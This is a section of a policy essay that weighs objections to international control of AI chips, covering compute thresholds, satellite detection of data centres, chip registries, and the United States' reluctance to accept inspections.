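### Can the designs survive the main objections?

O'Keefe concedes that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, and *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) adds that prohibited computation leaves no physical trace for inspectors to find. Supporters can reply that a group need only control large concentrations of the best chips, and would not have to inspect a hospital with one eight-chip server. Belfield puts these concentrations at less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips.

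This is a good reply only if dangerous work requires large clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s is about 600 times lower, so inspectors would need sales records and informants to enforce it, and might still miss some violations.

A weaker objection is that private companies supply the chips. Private companies also sell nuclear and chemical equipment, and governments control them through licences. However, four of the six companies in Belfield's minimal registry (Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) are also among the largest users of AI chips, so auditors would have to check their reports.

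Rapid change is a more serious problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a group that began by monitoring clusters of 10,000 chips would, four years later, have to monitor clusters of about 120 chips to catch the same capability. The draft treaty deals with this by restricting AI research, which few governments would accept. It also lets the head of its technical body change some thresholds immediately, for 30 days, while the Council decides whether to keep the change. A group of five could adopt that procedure without the rest of the treaty, and would avoid Wassenaar's long wait for the December plenary.

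Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about tracking new chips, which should still work as thresholds fall because officials would record each chip from the factory onwards. Tracking fails for chips that companies have already sold, which officials would have to find. Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips, but has located the data centres for only 15 per cent of the total. The longer governments wait to start a registry, the more chips they will have to find.

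American reluctance is the hardest problem. O'Keefe and Belfield's proposal would require the United States to regulate its own AI companies, the draft treaty would let Chinese inspectors into American data centres, and even Wolf and Weinstein's proposal would have Washington give up most of its extraterritorial power over members' exports. The current administration has been withdrawing from the existing regimes.

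As a more limited step, the United States could open some commercial data centres to inspection while keeping military ones closed. There is a nuclear precedent: the NPT does not require the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, but the United States voluntarily opened civilian facilities to the IAEA, partly to reassure countries that feared inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage.

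Washington still has little reason to make even that offer while it leads. Scher and Thiergart point out that the United States might not need an international agreement, at least in the short term, if export controls and strong security preserved its lead. But the Elcano Royal Institute estimates that lead at 6 to 18 months, compared with the four to five years Washington was aiming for at the start of the Biden administration. If the United States waits until it needs a suppliers' group, it may no longer control enough of the supply to persuade others to accept the checks.
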